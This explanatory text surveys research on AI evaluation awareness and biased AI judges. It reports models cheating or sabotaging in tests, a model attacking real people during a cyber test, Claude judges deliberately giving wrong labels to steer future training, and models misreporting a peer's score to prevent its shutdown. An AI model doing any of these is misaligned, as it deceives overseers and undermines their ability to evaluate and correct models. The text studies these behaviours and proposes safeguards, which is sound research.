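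A model can consider that it may be in a test without acting differently. Anthropic tried to measure how often this awareness does change what a model does by giving an investigator access to the model's internal activity and having a judge score the findings. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2's awareness of being tested appeared to shape a specific choice in 43 percent of audit transcripts, up from 32 percent for Claude Opus 5. The post mainly criticizes Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how far this changed the model's behavior, or in which direction. That gap is serious because a model could become more careful in a test or take more risks because it thinks nothing is real.

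*Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), a summary of a talk by Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, reports that suppressing models' awareness of a test increased covert harmful behavior and that adding awareness reduced it. In the experiment by peralice, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 percent of runs on a task built to tempt it. The rate fell to 7 percent when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behavior. The same line lowered Fable 5.1's rate only from 57 to 53 percent. peralice calls the results tentative, and they come from a single environment.

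In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found the opposite pattern. They compared how agents responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar situations during real use. All six models did worse in the tests. The gaps were largest for the models that most often stated a mistaken belief about the test's purpose. Telling an agent only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the correct purpose shifted its results substantially in one direction, and telling it an incorrect purpose shifted them substantially in the other.

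These findings may be compatible. The line that changed Fable 5.2's behavior mentioned what the benchmark measured, so it may have worked by conveying the test's purpose. If so, to correct a model's scores, testers need to know what the model thinks the test rewards as well as how often it suspects a test.

Comparing transcripts where a model says it suspects a test with those where it doesn't gives weak evidence about whether suspicion changes its behavior. In one scenario used by Lynch and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro covertly sabotaged an experiment in 7 of the 12 runs where it mentioned that it might be in a test, and in 4 of the 8 where it didn't. That is too few runs to show a difference. A model may also suspect a test without mentioning it, and the runs where it voices suspicion may differ in other ways.

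Using real conversations makes a test harder for a model to recognize. In *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* (2026), OpenAI researchers used conversations that users had with a recently deployed model to simulate the deployment of a new one. Other testers don't have such conversations, so the researchers also examined whether public ones could replace them. They compared the rates of undesirable behavior that GPT-5 Thinking found using public conversations with the company's best estimates from actual use. The researchers note that people now use AI differently, so older conversations may not bring out the same failures. Testing one new reply per conversation is also a poor substitute for testing an agent on a long task, where its early actions affect what happens later.

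Misconduct in a test still matters even if the model believed the situation was artificial. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied an AISI test in which Claude Mythos 5 attempted a cyberattack on real people unconnected to the task. When they recreated the situation, the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but gave invalid grounds. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating such behavior as important evidence of an alignment failure. However, the rate of misconduct in tests may overstate the rate in use, because Hsu and Arnesen's results show that a model can behave worse in tests.

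### Judges with a stake in the result

A judge's scores can also change when it has a preference about what happens next. Lynch and colleagues noticed that a Claude judge had mislabeled some transcripts in which Claude refused to run experiments that would harm fictional AI subjects. They tested this with 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused, on ethical grounds, to do work that would cause distress in AI models or support mass surveillance. The judge had to decide whether the model followed its operator's instructions, so the correct label was always "non-compliant", even if the refusal was admirable.

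The researchers changed only what the prompt said the labels would be used for. When it said that "non-compliant" transcripts would be used to train such behavior out of future models, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6 percent of calls. When it said this about "compliant" transcripts instead, the error rate fell to 16.7 percent. For Claude Opus 4.8, the rate fell from 74.4 to 3.3 percent. The transcripts were identical, so a failure to understand them can't explain the change. In some of their written reasoning, the judges acknowledged the refusal and then chose the wrong label because of its expected effect on training.

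Judges from other developers made this error much less often, at rates from 1.1 percent of calls for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 14.4 percent for Kimi K2.6. The researchers chose transcripts about values that Claude models tend to defend and didn't search as hard for topics that might sway other judges, so those judges may not be more trustworthy in general.

The researchers also tried two remedies while keeping the original consequence. One was a stricter rubric stating that any refusal, even an ethical one, counts as non-compliance. The other kept the original rubric but let the judge decline to label a transcript.

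| Judge | Wrong label, original rubric (%) | No valid label, stricter rubric (%) | Wrong label, original rubric with option to decline (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 85.6 | 75.6 | 4.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.4 | 1.1 | 16.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.2 | 37.8 | 26.7 |

The stricter rubric worked well for Opus 4.8, which gave the correct label in 92.2 percent of calls. Mythos Preview's wrong labels fell to 6.7 percent, but mostly because it stopped giving a valid label. An open refusal is better than a false label because the developer can see it and send the transcript to a person. Claude judges given the original rubric and the option to decline mostly declined. Some still gave the wrong label, and none gave the correct one.

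Leaving out the consequence also helps, but Mythos Preview still gave the wrong label in 27.8 percent of calls without it. The prompt still described the judge as part of a training pipeline, so the model might have inferred how the label would be used. In the cases the researchers inspected, however, the judges usually reinterpreted the rubric, for example by counting a refusal as compliance with a higher-level rule. A developer can test directly whether a judge has a stake in the outcome by giving it the same transcripts with opposite consequences and checking whether its labels change.

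An assessment can also have consequences for the model being assessed. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter et al., 2026) reports that some models misreported a peer's performance when a low score would have led to its shutdown. Nobody had told them to protect the peer, and the effect was stronger for peers that had cooperated with them before.

An independent replication with five of the models confirmed that they protected peers, and generally did so more when the peer had been cooperative. How often they do this is less certain, because the rates for Gemini 3 Flash differed from the original ones by more than 20 percentage points, although those for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10. The replication also replaced the AI peer with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. Across the four models tested this way, protection of humans and AI peers didn't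 differ significantly.

Loyalty to other AI systems therefore seems an unlikely explanation. The models may be reluctant to cause serious harm to anyone they have worked with, a trait that would be a problem in a judge, however appealing in a colleague. Choosing a judge from another model family wouldn't necessarily help, since it could be just as reluctant to have an unrelated model shut down. It would make more sense not to tell the judge about the assessed model's history or the consequences of a low score, and to let people decide what happens after the judge reports.
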